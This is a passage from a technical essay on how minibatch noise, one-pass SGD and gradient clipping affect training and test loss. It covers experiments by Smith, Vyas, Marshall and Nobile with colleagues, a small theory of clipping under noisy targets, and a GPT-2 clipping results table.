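Increasing the minibatch size from 256 to 2,048 reduced the noise, lowered the training loss and improved test accuracy, as expected if noise only gets in the way of optimisation. Increasing it from 2,048 to 16,384 cut the training loss by two thirds, but test accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Better optimisation can't explain why the noisier run had higher test accuracy there. Larger minibatches also reuse each image more often, which could cause overfitting by itself, but Smith and colleagues checked that a minibatch of 16,384 did no better with fewer steps.

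They also compared the learning rate that gives the lowest training loss with the one that gives the highest test accuracy. When they lengthened training from 50 to 6,400 passes with minibatches of 64, the best learning rate for training loss fell by a factor of 16, as optimisation theory would suggest, but the best one for test accuracy only halved. Minibatch noise grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/b, so good test accuracy required more noise than fitting the training set did. Most of the benefit came early in training, and a low learning rate at the end helped.

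### Seeing each example once

Stronger evidence comes from training that never reuses an example. During the first pass, the weights do not depend on the next example, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. One-pass SGD therefore optimises the population loss directly and can't overfit by reusing examples. From the second pass on, the weights depend on every example, and a step can lower the loss on those examples without lowering it on new ones.

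In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared training in one pass over the data with training that reuses data, with at least four runs per setting. For the single pass, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text. For reuse, they trained the same models with repeated passes over 50,000 images or about 100 million tokens. A third experiment, on ImageNet, only approximated one pass, since it used ten passes over randomly altered images.

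When training reused the data, large minibatches gave a lower test loss at first, but small ones eventually did better. In one-pass training, large minibatches gave a lower test loss at any given number of steps. Small minibatches did better there only when compared at the same number of examples, because they allow more steps on the same data.

Vyas and colleagues also reduced the noise partway through training by raising the language model's minibatch from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps. The loss dropped sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a model that had used 512 from the start. After the switch, the model's predictions differed from those of a low-noise model with the same loss about as much as two low-noise models' predictions differed from each other. They conclude that one-pass SGD follows roughly the path of noiseless gradient descent, with random deviations that only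 slow progress.

For a quadratic loss with added Gaussian noise, there is a proof that the average path is the same at every noise strength and that stronger noise raises the expected loss. Together with the results of Smith and colleagues, this suggests that minibatch noise improves test results mainly by limiting the harm from reusing data, which fits the overfitting explanation.

In their experiments on CIFAR-5m, a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss even in one-pass training. A regulariser known for reducing overfitting can therefore also help when no training data is reused.

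### When clipping helps in one pass

Marshall, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *To Clip or Not to Clip*, worked out exactly when clipping helps one-pass training on a simple problem. A linear model predicts a number from Gaussian inputs, the loss is half the squared error, and each step uses one new example. The targets contain random errors that no model can predict. In the limit of many input dimensions, two numbers describe the effect of clipping:

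- μ is the fraction of the average gradient that remains after clipping. For Gaussian inputs it equals the probability that clipping leaves a gradient unchanged.
- ν is the mean squared prediction error after clipping, divided by its value without clipping. It measures how much noise remains.

Let R be the part of the loss that a better model could remove, and σ² the variance of the errors in the targets. When all input directions have equal variance, R changes at the rate

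−2ημR + (η²/2) · ν · (2R + σ²)

The first term is progress and the second is the harm from noise. The best learning rate is 2μR / (ν(2R + σ²)), and substituting it gives a rate of −(μ²/ν) · R² / (R + σ²/2). Without clipping, μ and ν are both 1, so clipping speeds up well-tuned training exactly when μ²/ν is above 1.

If the errors in the targets are Gaussian, clipping does not speed up training at any threshold. Clipping at one standard deviation of the prediction error gives μ = 0.68 and ν = 0.52, so μ²/ν is 0.90 and training is about 10% slower. If instead a fifth of the targets are off by 10 in either direction and the model's own errors have a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 gives μ = 0.55 and ν = 0.029, so μ²/ν is about 10 and the loss falls about ten times as fast. With Cauchy errors, whose variance is infinite, SGD converges with clipping but not without it.

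In the second case, clipping reduces the damage from wrong targets without preventing any memorisation, because the model never sees a target twice. Part of the gain in the wrong-label experiments could come from the same effect, at least for per-example clipping. Higher test accuracy under label noise therefore does not by itself show that clipping reduced memorisation.

Clipping also multiplies the largest stable learning rate by μ/ν. In the Gaussian example this ratio is 1.32, so clipping allows a learning rate about a third higher, even though it can't speed up well-tuned training. An experiment that compares clipping with SGD at too high a learning rate could therefore find a benefit that tuning the learning rate would also have provided.

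Marshall and colleagues' equations closely matched the loss of linear models trained on CIFAR-10 and on Wikipedia text, but deep networks are more complicated. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues found that gradient noise is close to Gaussian for ResNets trained on ImageNet and heavy-tailed for BERT trained on text. If the theory carries over to deep networks, clipping should help language models more than image models.

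### Language-model pretraining

Nekrasova and colleagues note that developers clip gradients when pretraining language models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA. Pretraining often makes close to one pass over a large text collection, so better optimisation is a more plausible reason for any gain than less overfitting.

Nobile and Grohs trained their 124-million-weight GPT-2 model from scratch for 5,000 steps. Each step used 64 groups of eight text sequences and a clipping threshold of 1. The table compares the usual clipping of the final gradient with clipping each group's gradient.

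| Learning rate | Validation loss, clipping once | Validation loss, clipping each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 3.3495 | 3.3405 |
| 0.0008 | 3.3114 | 3.3059 |
| 0.0010 | 3.2922 | 3.2830 |

Clipping each group lowered the loss by 0.006 to 0.009 at every learning rate. Raising the learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0010 lowered it by about 0.057, at least six times as much, and the highest rate tested was still the best. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, though the direction was the same in all three comparisons.

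The 5,000 steps covered about 2.6 billion tokens, and the dataset, OpenWebText, has about nine billion. The model therefore saw most of its training text at most once, so less overfitting can explain little of any gain. The experiment has no run without clipping, so it shows where to clip but not how much clipping contributes. Per-example clipping also improved training of the GPT-2 model, but the extra computing time outweighed the gain.
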